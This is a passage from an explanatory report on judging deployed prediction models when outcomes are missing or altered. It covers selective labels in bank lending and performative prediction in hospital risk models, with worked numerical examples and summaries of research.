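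The second bank's published rate is lower because it lends to fewer people. An overseer would need to compare the models at the same approval rate, and the worst-case bounds do not help with this. For the second bank, the bounds on the default rate among all applicants are 0.9% and 70.9%.

### Adjusting for recorded details

Analysts can narrow the range by assuming that declined applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. Statisticians then call the outcomes missing at random, although the missingness is random only within each group of similar applicants. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective labels fit this description under "selection on observables", which means that approval gives no further information about the risk of default once the recorded details are known.

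The analyst groups applicants by their recorded details, calculates the share of each group that the bank approved, and gives each approved applicant a weight of one divided by that share. In the example, people in the safest band have a weight of 1. Approved people in the middle band have a weight of 2, because each also represents someone who lost the lottery. The 1,600 defaults in the middle band therefore count as 3,200, which is the correct total for the band.

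The method also requires overlap, meaning that every group must have some chance of approval. The riskiest band has none, so it has no observed outcomes to reweight. The analyst knows only that between 0 and 20,000 of its members would have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, a range half as wide as the original. An analyst who overlooked the missing band would count 4,000 defaults among 80,000 reweighted applicants and report 5%, half the true rate.

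The lottery made reweighting possible in the middle band, but most decision rules do not include one. If a bank approves everyone whose predicted risk is below a fixed threshold and rejects everyone else, each applicant's chance of approval is either 100% or zero. Every approved applicant then has a weight of 1, so reweighting changes nothing, and the groups above the threshold have no approved applicants. For example, if the first bank had approved only the safest band, its default rate would have been 2% both before and after reweighting.

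An analyst could instead extend the pattern among approved applicants to those above the threshold. Suppose the three bands are equally spaced on the bank's credit score. A straight line through 2% and 8% predicts a risk of 14% in the riskiest band, which makes the rate among all applicants 6.8%. A straight line in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses, predicts 27% and an overall rate of 9.4%. Both lines fit the approved applicants equally well, so the analyst cannot tell from their records which is closer to the truth.

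Human decisions can also lack overlap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that in New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Their remedy relies on agreement among experts. If experts almost never make the choice that would reveal the outcome for a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes the experts are right about such cases and fills in the outcome they expected. The analyst then uses reweighting for the remaining cases.

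De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate. For investigated referrals, the researchers could see whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. They filled in the outcome wherever the estimated chance of investigation was below 5%. This made no difference to overall performance, probably because few referrals were so clear-cut. They also built a partly artificial dataset in which the workers were always right to screen out a call. On that dataset, a model trained only on investigated calls performed very badly at some thresholds, and this showed only when the evaluation included the screened-out calls.

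The remedy suits cases where experts are nearly certain and have good reason to be. In the lending example, it would count everyone in the riskiest band as a future defaulter and put the overall default rate at 24%, although 70% of that band would have repaid. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may also agree because they share a misconception or a bias.

### Comparing decision-makers who disagree

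People often act on information that the records do not contain. This makes overlap more likely, because two applicants with the same file may receive different decisions, but it undermines the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. By contrast, an analyst who has all the inputs to an automated rule can be sure that no unrecorded information influenced the decision, but overlap fails.

Suppose that before the bank bought its model, it randomly assigned applicants to three loan officers, who decided whom to approve. Each officer handled 10,000 applications, including 4,000 from the middle band. The officers approved everyone in the safest band and nobody in the riskiest. In the middle band, they met the applicants and approved those who made the best impression. These impressions helped predict default, with risks of 3%, 6%, 9% and 14% from the quarter who made the best impression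 to the quarter who made the worst.

| Officer | Middle-band applicants approved | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Moderate | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% |
| Lenient | 3,000 | 180 | 6.0% |
| If an officer had approved all 4,000 | 4,000 | 320 | 8.0% |

The bank can observe only the first three rows. Together, the three officers approved 6,000 people from the middle band, and 5% of them defaulted. An analyst who assumed that outcomes were missing at random would estimate the risk in the band at 5%, when the true risk is 8%.

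Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction to compare a model with human decision-makers in this situation. The analyst starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-maker approved and removes those the model rates riskiest until the approval rate falls to the level of interest. All the remaining cases have known outcomes. To evaluate the bank's model at an approval rate of 60%, the analyst starts with the lenient officer's 7,000 approvals and removes 1,000 people from the middle band, chosen at random because the model cannot distinguish between people in that band. That leaves 4,000 people from the safest band with 80 defaults and 2,000 from the middle band with about 120, for a default rate of 3.3%.

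The analyst can then compare this with the moderate officer, who also approved 60% of applicants and had 170 defaults, or 2.8%. The officer did better than the model in this example, but real comparisons have sometimes favoured the model. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to evaluate a model for bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Chen, Li and Mao write in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025) that this line of work showed that algorithms can do better than some judges at reducing reoffending.

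Contraction relies on decision-makers receiving similar cases, as they do under random assignment. Even then, it can make the model look better than it is. If the bank's model chose from all the applicants, it would have a default rate of 4% at this approval rate. Contraction gives 3.3% because the lenient officer had already turned away the worst quarter of the middle band. The estimate would have been correct if she had approved the whole band. The error is smaller when the model and the lenient decision-maker agree more closely about whom to turn down. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, observe that contraction returns a single point from the range of values that the data allow.

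Contraction also cannot evaluate approval rates above the lenient officer's 70%, and it uses only her cases. If she had seen 500 applicants instead of 10,000, the final group would contain 300 people and about ten defaults. The 95% margin of error would be about two percentage points, too large to distinguish the model's default rate from the moderate officer's.

Chen, Li and Mao use all of the decision-makers by treating the assignment of cases as an instrument, a source of variation that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Officers must differ in leniency, their assignment must be unrelated to applicants' unrecorded characteristics, and the officer must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. Random assignment helps greatly with the second condition. For applicants with recorded details X, the formula is

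risk of default = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

where D is 1 for an approved applicant, Y is 1 for a default and Z is the officer. With two officers, this is the number of extra defaults under the more lenient one divided by the number of extra approvals, if both saw equally many applicants.

The moderate officer approved 1,000 more people from the middle band than the strict officer did and had 60 more defaults, so the formula gives a risk of 6%. The lenient officer had 90 more defaults than the moderate one, which gives a risk of 9%. The true risk is 8%. The formula finds the risk among the extra people the more lenient officer approves, which equals the risk for the whole band only if these people are typical of the band. More precisely, an applicant's unrecorded risk must be uncorrelated with how much the choice of officer affects their chance of approval. Chen, Li and Mao prove that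 the formula is right only under this condition, and they call the assumptions for an exact answer "overly strong". Skilled officers violate the condition because they approve the safest applicants first.

They therefore also derive bounds that do not depend on it. Random assignment helps here too, because each officer's worst-case bounds must contain the risk of the same population. The lenient officer had 180 defaults and left 1,000 middle-band outcomes unknown, so the risk in the band is between 4.5% and 29.5%. The strict officer's bounds, 0.8% to 75.8%, do not narrow this range.

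Economists have used another approach, the selection model, since James Heckman's work in the 1970s. It has one equation for the decision and another for the outcome, and allows unrecorded influences on the two to be related. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) applies it to yes-or-no outcomes, such as default. The analyst first estimates each applicant's chance of approval, then how default among approved applicants depends on their recorded details and that chance.

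In the middle band, the default rate among approved applicants rises from 3% to 4.5% to 6% as the approval rate rises from 25% to 50% to 75%. This suggests that officers use information that is not in the records. To estimate the default rate for all applicants in the band, the analyst extends the trend to an approval rate of 100%. A straight line gives 7.5%. The traditional assumption, that the unrecorded influences follow a joint normal distribution, gives about 8.5%.

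Khan and colleagues estimate the shape of the relationship from the data instead of assuming a bell curve, and their method can handle many recorded details. They still assume that unrecorded influences are independent of the recorded ones. This would be false if, for example, an officer learned more from meeting a self-employed applicant than from meeting a salaried one. Their method also cannot estimate what happens above the highest approval rate in the data.

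### Limiting how much declined applicants can differ

Rambachan and colleagues ask the analyst to state how large the effect of unrecorded information could plausibly be, rather than trying to estimate it. Within each group of similar applicants, the analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on the difference in default rates between declined and approved applicants. The method then finds the range of performance that these limits allow. Setting both limits to zero assumes that the outcomes are missing at random, while setting no limits gives the worst-case bounds.

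The lenient officer approved 3,000 of her middle-band applicants and declined 1,000. Of those approved, 6% defaulted. If the analyst assumes that the declined applicants were no safer and at most ten percentage points riskier, their default rate would be between 6% and 16%, and the rate for the whole band would be between 6% and 8.5%. This range includes the true rate of 8%. If the analyst allowed a difference of only five points, the range would end at 7.25% and exclude the true rate, because the real difference is eight points.

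The approved applicants' outcomes don't show which limit is right. Other data can help, and Rambachan and colleagues show how to derive limits from it. For example, an analyst may be able to see whether declined applicants defaulted on credit from another lender. Differences between randomly assigned officers can also supply limits.

An analyst who cannot settle on a limit can work backwards from a conclusion. Suppose the bank claims that fewer than 7% of applicants in the middle band would default if it approved them all. This is true only if the declined applicants would default at a rate below 10%, which is less than four percentage points above the rate for approved applicants. Rambachan and colleagues use the term "breakdown level" for the point at which a conclusion fails. An overseer can then ask whether loan officers are good enough at spotting bad risks to produce a difference that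 large.

The researchers applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded information, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes than for those with lower incomes. They then calculated how much declined applicants would have to differ from approved ones for this gap to disappear among all applicants. Changing the limit on this difference also considerably changed which applicants their own models rated as risky.

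The method requires every group to have some chance of approval, so it does not help when approval depends on a fixed threshold. Sensible limits are also harder to set when several decisions come before the outcome. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it offers a loan and the applicant accepts the terms, and an analyst who understands the bank's decisions may know little about the applicant's.

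Researchers normally apply all of these methods except the worst-case bounds to individual records. Contraction requires the model's score for each of the lenient officer's cases. The instrument and the selection models require each applicant's recorded details, decision and outcome, and the instrument also requires the identity of the decision-maker. An outside overseer rarely has any of this. In this simple example, a table of applications, approvals and defaults by risk band and officer would be enough, but real files contain far more detail than such a table could show. A bank that has fully automated its decisions no longer has officers to compare, even if full records are available.

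### Accuracy and fairness together

Missing outcomes also make it harder for regulators to determine whether the provider could have used an equally accurate model that discriminated less between groups. Under US employment law, a job-related hiring procedure that disadvantages a protected group can still be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* offers auditors a way to search for such an alternative.

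*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the trade-off between fairness and accuracy across all models that use the same inputs. It describes each model by its expected error for each of two groups and by the gap in treatment between the groups. A model is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other model improves one of these three figures without making another worse. In one version, the gap is the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive a given decision. An overseer can calculate this gap from approvals alone, but the expected errors depend on the missing outcomes.

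For this version, the researchers provide a test that makes no assumption about how cases were selected. It checks whether any values for the missing outcomes would put the model on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and does not widen the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

The observed outcomes are sometimes enough to establish that one model is better than another, whatever the unobserved outcomes would have been. Suppose a bank approved 900 of 1,000 applicants with identical details, and 600 of them defaulted. Declining all 1,000 would have been right at least 600 times, while approving them all would have been right at most 400 times, regardless of what the other 100 would have done. If the model passes the test, the overseer learns only that it could be on the frontier, and a better alternative may still exist.

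To estimate the frontier itself and test directly for a less discriminatory alternative, Liu, Molinari and Velez assume that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case has at least some minimum chance of having its outcome observed. The second assumption fails if a provider applies a fixed threshold to every case. The provider could partly meet it by approving a few of the people it would otherwise decline, though this would lead to extra defaults. *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to choose these cases that cut the cost of an audit by around 50% compared with simpler approaches.

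## Outcomes that the model's decisions change

When a bank declines an applicant, an analyst can at least see that the outcome is missing. In the running example, every flagged patient has a recorded outcome, but the analyst cannot tell from the records which outcomes treatment changed.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would influence the economy and so invalidate itself. A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a traffic service predicts a clear road and drivers then fill it. A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the outcome more likely. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower its model rates as risky. The higher payments can then cause the predicted default.

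In the patient example, the result can move in either direction, depending on what the hospital does to flagged patients. The rows below have the same flags and the same untreated outcomes, and differ only in the effect of acting on a flag.

| Effect of acting on a flag | Events | Precision | Sensitivity | AUC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 30% | 60% | 0.72 |
| Prevents half of events | 7,000 | 15% | 43% | 0.62 |
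| Prevents 90% of events | 4,600 | 3% | 13% | 0.46 |
| Doubles events | 16,000 | 60% | 75% | 0.83 |

If treatment prevents 90% of events, flagged patients have an event rate of 3%, compared with 5% for everyone else. The model then looks worse than chance, because its sensitivity is below the 20% expected from flagging 20,000 patients at random. The last row might describe a hospital that withdraws care from flagged patients. The model looks best in that row, although more patients come to harm there than in any other.

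In general, if acting on flags prevents a share e of the events among flagged patients, the recorded precision is the true precision multiplied by 1 − e. The recorded sensitivity is s(1 − e) / (1 − se), where s is the true sensitivity. In this example, the recorded AUC drops below 0.5 once treatment prevents more than five-sixths of the events among flagged patients.

Some self-fulfilling predictions change how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls these "operative" and those that change the outcome "transformative". When doctors withdraw life support because a poor outcome was predicted, the patient might have died even with continued care, or might have lived. The record is the same in both cases, so doctors cannot use it to learn how often such predictions are wrong.

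*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how this could prevent a hospital from noticing medical progress. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to decide who may have venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, which might include patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. Fewer of these patients survive without ECMO, which seems to confirm the rule. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

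### How much difference acting on a prediction makes

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) gives some idea of the size of these effects in practice. It uses machine learning to alert clinicians to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital encounters over two years at five hospitals and generated 31,591 alerts, with a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. They had already seen the alert when they decided whether a patient had sepsis, so the 38% is not quite the precision defined earlier.

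In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues studied patient outcomes under TREWS. Physician's Weekly reports that the system monitored 590,736 patients during the study, which focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom it had identified before they received antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for other differences, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14% in the first group and 18% in the second.

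The study compared faster responses with slower ones and had no group without TREWS, so it does not show how many lives the system saved. Clinicians may also confirm an alert sooner when the case is more clear-cut or the ward is less busy, and researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. The result is good evidence that prompt responses are associated with higher survival, but weaker evidence that the alerts caused the improvement.

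Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, and only three of them measured real clinical outcomes. One was a single-centre trial in Thailand that randomised clusters of patients. With the alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. The gap was still about 5.5 percentage points after three hours. Alerts can therefore change what doctors do, which is the first step towards changing outcomes.

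*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies that measured deaths. In this meta-analysis, alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (95% interval 9% to 29%), but not with a clear change in admissions to intensive care. If the alerts caused the whole difference, a mortality model that was well calibrated before they were introduced would now predict about 123 deaths for every 100 that occurred.

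These effects are large enough to distort a model's measured accuracy, but they cannot explain every poor result. The evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model mentioned earlier found a sensitivity of 33% and, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), a precision of 12%. If the model's true sensitivity were 82%, the same as for TREWS, the formula above implies that clinicians would have had to prevent about 89% of the sepsis cases it flagged for the recorded figure to fall to 33%. That seems implausible, so successful treatment probably explains little of the model's low sensitivity.

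### Judging a deployment by the change in AUC

An overseer can be wrong to conclude that a model is failing because its AUC fell after deployment, or that it is working well because its AUC rose. In a 2025 journal paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when these conclusions are wrong in a very simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group for which the model predicts a higher chance of the outcome. The mix of patients stays the same.

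Under these assumptions, deployment changes the treatment of only one of the two groups, so any change in outcomes comes from that group. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together, whether or not anyone is better off.

Invented numbers show how this works in the hypothetical radiotherapy example from the first section. A cancer centre has 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Without it, survival in the slow group would be the same, but only 20% of the fast group would survive. The centre now gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%, which is the slow group.

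| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow group alive at six months | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Fast group alive at six months | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Deaths within six months | 500 | 600 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two predicted values, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of cases without the outcome that the model classifies correctly). Both were 60% before deployment. Afterwards, 300 of the 400 survivors are from the slow group (75%) and 400 of the 600 patients who die are from the fast group (67%), so the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model seems to predict better than before, even though the centre has caused 100 extra deaths.

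Van Amsterdam and colleagues list every combination of this kind. To use their results, an overseer needs to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whom doctors treated before, and whether the AUC rose or fell:

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Treated before | AUC rose | AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, treat those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Bad outcome, treat those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
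| Good outcome, treat those likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good outcome, treat those likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy centre is in the last row. The running example is in the first row because the hospital previously treated no one. In that example, the model's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.62 while the number of events fell from 10,000 to 7,000.

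Now suppose the hospital had previously treated all 100,000 patients and that treatment prevents half of the events in both groups. There would have been 5,000 events, and the model's AUC would have been 0.71. Treating only flagged patients would again reduce the AUC to 0.62, but events would rise to 7,000. The patients and the final policy are the same in both cases, and the AUC falls by almost the same amount, but deployment prevented 3,000 events in the first case and caused 2,000 in the second.

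In the simple setting, if a treatment helps everyone, giving it only to high-risk patients always lowers the AUC, while giving it only to patients who are likely to do well never lowers it. Neither result depends on how well the model ranked patients in the historical data, so good results in earlier validation studies do not protect against a harmful policy.

The researchers also ran a numerical experiment with a range of treatment effects, keeping only cases where treatment helped on average. Harmful policies raised the AUC even when the effects were not extreme, sometimes by more than 0.1.

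Real hospitals seldom meet the assumptions, because doctors usually treated some patients before the model arrived. In one version of the running example, they treated 30,000 on their own judgement. Deployment then takes treatment away from some people and gives it to others, so the table no longer applies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model that wasn't properly tested before deployment did harm. For new models, they prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model.

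### Calibration before and after deployment

Calibration is more informative, though people can easily misread it too. The first section mentioned a proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues about models that stay calibrated after deployment. It rests on one equation. For each group, treatment is 1 if the group receives it and 0 if not, so

change in event rate = (new treatment − old treatment) × (event rate if treated − event rate if untreated).

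If predictions match the event rates both before and after deployment, those rates must be equal and the left side is zero. One of the terms on the right must then be zero, so either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect.

The proof relies on each group having its own predicted risk. When a model uses many features, different kinds of patients can share a prediction. Suppose treatment prevents some events in one half of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% and causes the same number in the other half. The model stays calibrated, even though the policy has helped some patients and harmed others.

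The equation also helps explain a loss of calibration. If a model was calibrated before deployment and nothing else has changed, the gap between a group's predicted and recorded rates is the effect of the new policy on that group. At the cancer centre, comparing the predicted survival of 40% with the recorded survival of 20% would have revealed the harm, which the AUC did not show.

However, the condition that nothing else has changed is hard to meet. If the fast-growing tumours had become more aggressive, survival would also have fallen short of the prediction. An overseer could not distinguish the two explanations using only the calibration figures.

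Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency published between 2021 and 2023. They found that the monitoring it recommends mostly concerns predictive performance. They would prefer to put changes in treatment and patients' outcomes first.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

Providers often retrain a model on recent data when its predictions no longer match the recorded outcomes. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warned that retraining may be the wrong response, because the more a model and the treatment it triggers improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. They recommend including the treatment in the model, so that a treated patient's good outcome is not taken as a sign of low underlying risk.

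In the running example, suppose the hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the provider retrains the model each year on the previous year's outcomes without recording who was treated. In the first year, the model correctly predicts that 30% of the flagged group would have the event without treatment. Doctors treat the group, and 15% have the event. The retrained model then predicts 15%, which is below the threshold, so no one in the group is treated and 30% have the event. In the third year, the prediction is 30% again. The hospital system's published count alternates between 7,000 and 10,000 from year to year, although its patients and the treatment stay the same.

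Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced a general framework for such feedback in 2020 and called it performative prediction. It starts from a distribution map D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model the provider deploys.

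Let Risk(θ, D) be a model's average error on a distribution D. The performative risk is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces, Risk(θ, D(θ)). There are two ways for a model to be the best:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on the data that its deployment produced. Retraining on those data gives the provider no reason to change it.
- A model is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest of all, when every model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

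In the alternating example, no prediction for the flagged group can come true. A prediction above 20% leads to an event rate of 15%, and any other prediction leads to a rate of 30%. The sharp threshold causes this. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true despite its influence if the outcome responds to it continuously, without sudden jumps.

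Suppose instead that doctors treat the group more intensively the higher its predicted risk, so that its event rate is 30% minus half the prediction. A prediction of 30% still leads to a rate of 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, which leads to less treatment and a rate of 22.5%. With further retraining, the prediction moves to 22.5%, then to about 19%, and eventually settles at 20%, where it is correct and the model is stable.

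But 20% of the group now have the event, or 4,000 patients a year, compared with 3,000 when the model predicted 30%. The retrained model is accurate because its lower predictions led doctors to treat less.

The stable model is not optimal either. If error means the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (0 or 1), the stable model's average error is 0.160. Predicting 27.5% gives the lowest possible average error, 0.149, even though only about 16% of the group would then have the event.

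Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain such results by dividing the change in performative risk into learning and steering. Learning means predicting better under current conditions, and steering means changing the conditions so that prediction becomes easier. Raising the prediction from 20% to 27.5% increases the error on the existing data by 0.006, but it also leads doctors to prevent more events, which lowers the error by 0.017. Patients benefit here, but "optimal" refers only to prediction error, which a provider could also reduce by making a bad outcome almost certain.

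The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles down. It depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. (This has nothing to do with the share of events that a model flags.)
- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the error function changes as the data change.
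- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.

If εβ/γ is below 1, exactly one model is stable, and retraining converges to it. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance from 20% halves each round, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5.

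If doctors responded more strongly, so that the event rate was 30% minus 1.2 times the prediction, the ratio would be 1.2. If the first prediction were 20%, the next four would be 6%, 22.8%, 2.6% and 26.8%, and the predictions would eventually alternate between 0 and 30%. Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. A fixed treatment threshold can violate the limit on sensitivity, because a tiny change in the model can change whether a patient is treated.

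Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A provider can check stability by retraining on the data that its current model has produced, but to check optimality it would need to know what data every other model would produce. An overseer should therefore not give too much weight to a provider's report that retraining no longer improves its model. In the example, retraining would no longer improve the model at 20%, even though there would be 1,000 more events a year than under the original model.

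The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before it. This is doubtful in medicine, where last year's treatment may affect this year's patients.

Simulations suggest that retraining a model can substantially worsen its performance. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a 2023 study in which Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios. When the hospital used a mortality model and then retrained it once, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if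 the hospital had already been using a kidney injury model. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

In the second and third scenarios, overseers might blame a mortality model for a decline that a different model caused. If doctors prevent kidney injury, they also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the data for any model that predicts death. The exact losses depend on the researchers' assumptions about how doctors would respond and how well treatment would work, so they are not forecasts for a particular hospital. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep a record of which patients' care the predictions influenced, because most remedies require one.

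With such a record, a provider could give less weight to influenced outcomes when it retrains the model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests this for models that predict whether treatment is futile. But influenced cases may be unlike the others. If doctors withdraw treatment from every patient with a very poor prediction, the remaining data contain nobody like those patients, and the provider again faces the problem of selective labels. The paper's more promising suggestion is to look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, or whose doctors had no prediction. These patients could show how often the predictions were wrong, if they were otherwise similar.

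### Changed outcomes and changed populations

The distribution map covers any change that follows deployment, so it is hard to draw specific conclusions from it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) studies a narrower case, in which a decision about a person affects only that person's outcome. Its example is an early-warning system in schools. A prediction that a student is unlikely to graduate may lead the school to help, which changes the student's chance of graduating but not their background or past test scores.

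Formally, people with features x come from a fixed population, and the chance of the event is a function p*(x, d) of those features and the decision d. In the patient example, each kind of patient has one risk without treatment and another with it, while the mix of patients stays the same.

Deploying a model can also change which people appear in its data and what features they have. Fybish and Susnjak mention that a triage system may change who comes to the hospital, and that patients who want follow-up care might exaggerate their symptoms to get a high-risk score. Borrowers may change their payment patterns to get a better score from a credit model. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that a family might buy books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

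Both kinds of change can reduce a model's measured precision. Suppose 5,000 patients who would not have had an event exaggerate their symptoms and get flagged. The model now flags 25,000 patients, of whom 6,000 would have an event without treatment, so its precision on untreated outcomes falls from 30% to 24%. This is a real loss, because the hospital is treating 5,000 more people for no benefit. By contrast, the original model's recorded precision fell from 30% to 15% because treatment worked.

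If treatment changes only outcomes and the provider does not retrain the model, the number of flags should stay at about 20,000. A rise to 25,000 suggests that the patients or their recorded features have changed, though possibly for a reason unrelated to the model, such as an ageing population.

The narrower case also makes it easier to separate predicting outcomes from changing them. A school that wants accurate forecasts may need to make different decisions from a school that wants more students to graduate, even if both have the same information. Kim and Perdomo prove that a single predictor can support near-optimal decisions for many such goals if it estimates each person's chance of the event under every available decision. They also show how to build one with standard machine-learning methods, however complicated the true relationship between decisions and outcomes. Their method requires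 data from randomised decisions, so a provider that has always followed its model's recommendations would first have to randomise some of its decisions.

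## What can be inferred when both effects meet an aggregate figure

A short equation relates the published event rate to the model's performance. Let b be the base rate and s the model's sensitivity. As in the previous section, e is the share of events among flagged patients that treatment prevents. Without treatment, a share b of all patients would have the event. The model flags a share s of them, and treatment prevents a share e of the events in that flagged group. The published rate R is what remains:

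R = b − b·s·e = b(1 − s·e).

In the running example, this is 10% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 7%.

The equation assumes that treatment causes no events, that acting on flags has no effect on unflagged patients, and that the hospital system records every event. Small violations of these assumptions can noticeably change the sensitivity estimate. If nurses spent so much time on flagged patients that events among unflagged patients rose by a tenth, from 4,000 to 4,400, the published rate would be 7.4%. An overseer who knew b and e but not about this spillover would calculate a sensitivity of 52% instead of 60%.

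Even when the assumptions hold, different combinations of b, s and e can produce the same rate. Each of these hospital systems has 100,000 patients, flags 20,000 of them and publishes a rate of 7%:

| | b | s | e | Events among flagged | Events among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Perfect sensitivity, weaker treatment | 10% | 100% | 30% | 7,000 | 0 |
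| Random flagging, healthier patients | 7.78% | 20% | 50% | 778 | 6,222 |

More data would not help the overseer to tell them apart, because all three systems have the same underlying rate.

An overseer who knows the base rate b can also calculate the product s·e, which equals 1 − R/b, or 30% when b is 10%. This is the share of all events that the deployment prevented, compared with treating no one. The overseer would then know how much good the deployment did, but not how much of it was due to the model and how much to the treatment.

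### Ranges for sensitivity

Rearranging the equation gives

s = (b − R) / (b·e).

An overseer who can bound b and e can therefore bound s. Suppose b is between 9% and 11% and e is between 0.4 and 0.6. Sensitivity is lowest when the base rate is low and the treatment works well, because catching few events is then enough to explain the published rate. With b at 9% and e at 0.6, s is 0.37. With b at 11% and e at 0.4, it is 0.91. The range is wide, but it excludes 0.20, the sensitivity of random flagging.

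If the base rate could be as low as 8%, the minimum would fall to 0.21, barely better than random. The base rate has such a large effect because the formula depends on the difference between b and R, which is small. Lowering b by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, reduces the estimated number of prevented events by a third, from 3,000 to 2,000.

The overseer can also work backwards to a breakdown level, the base rate above which the model must be better than random. If e is at most 0.6, this level is 7.95%. Without any information about e, it is 8.75%, because treatment cannot prevent more events than the model flagged, so s must be at least 1 − R/b.

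The event rate before deployment can serve as the base rate only if no one was receiving the treatment then. In the first section's example, doctors were already treating patients on their own judgement, and the earlier rate was 6.5%. An overseer who used that as the base rate would calculate a negative sensitivity.

### What separate rates by decision add

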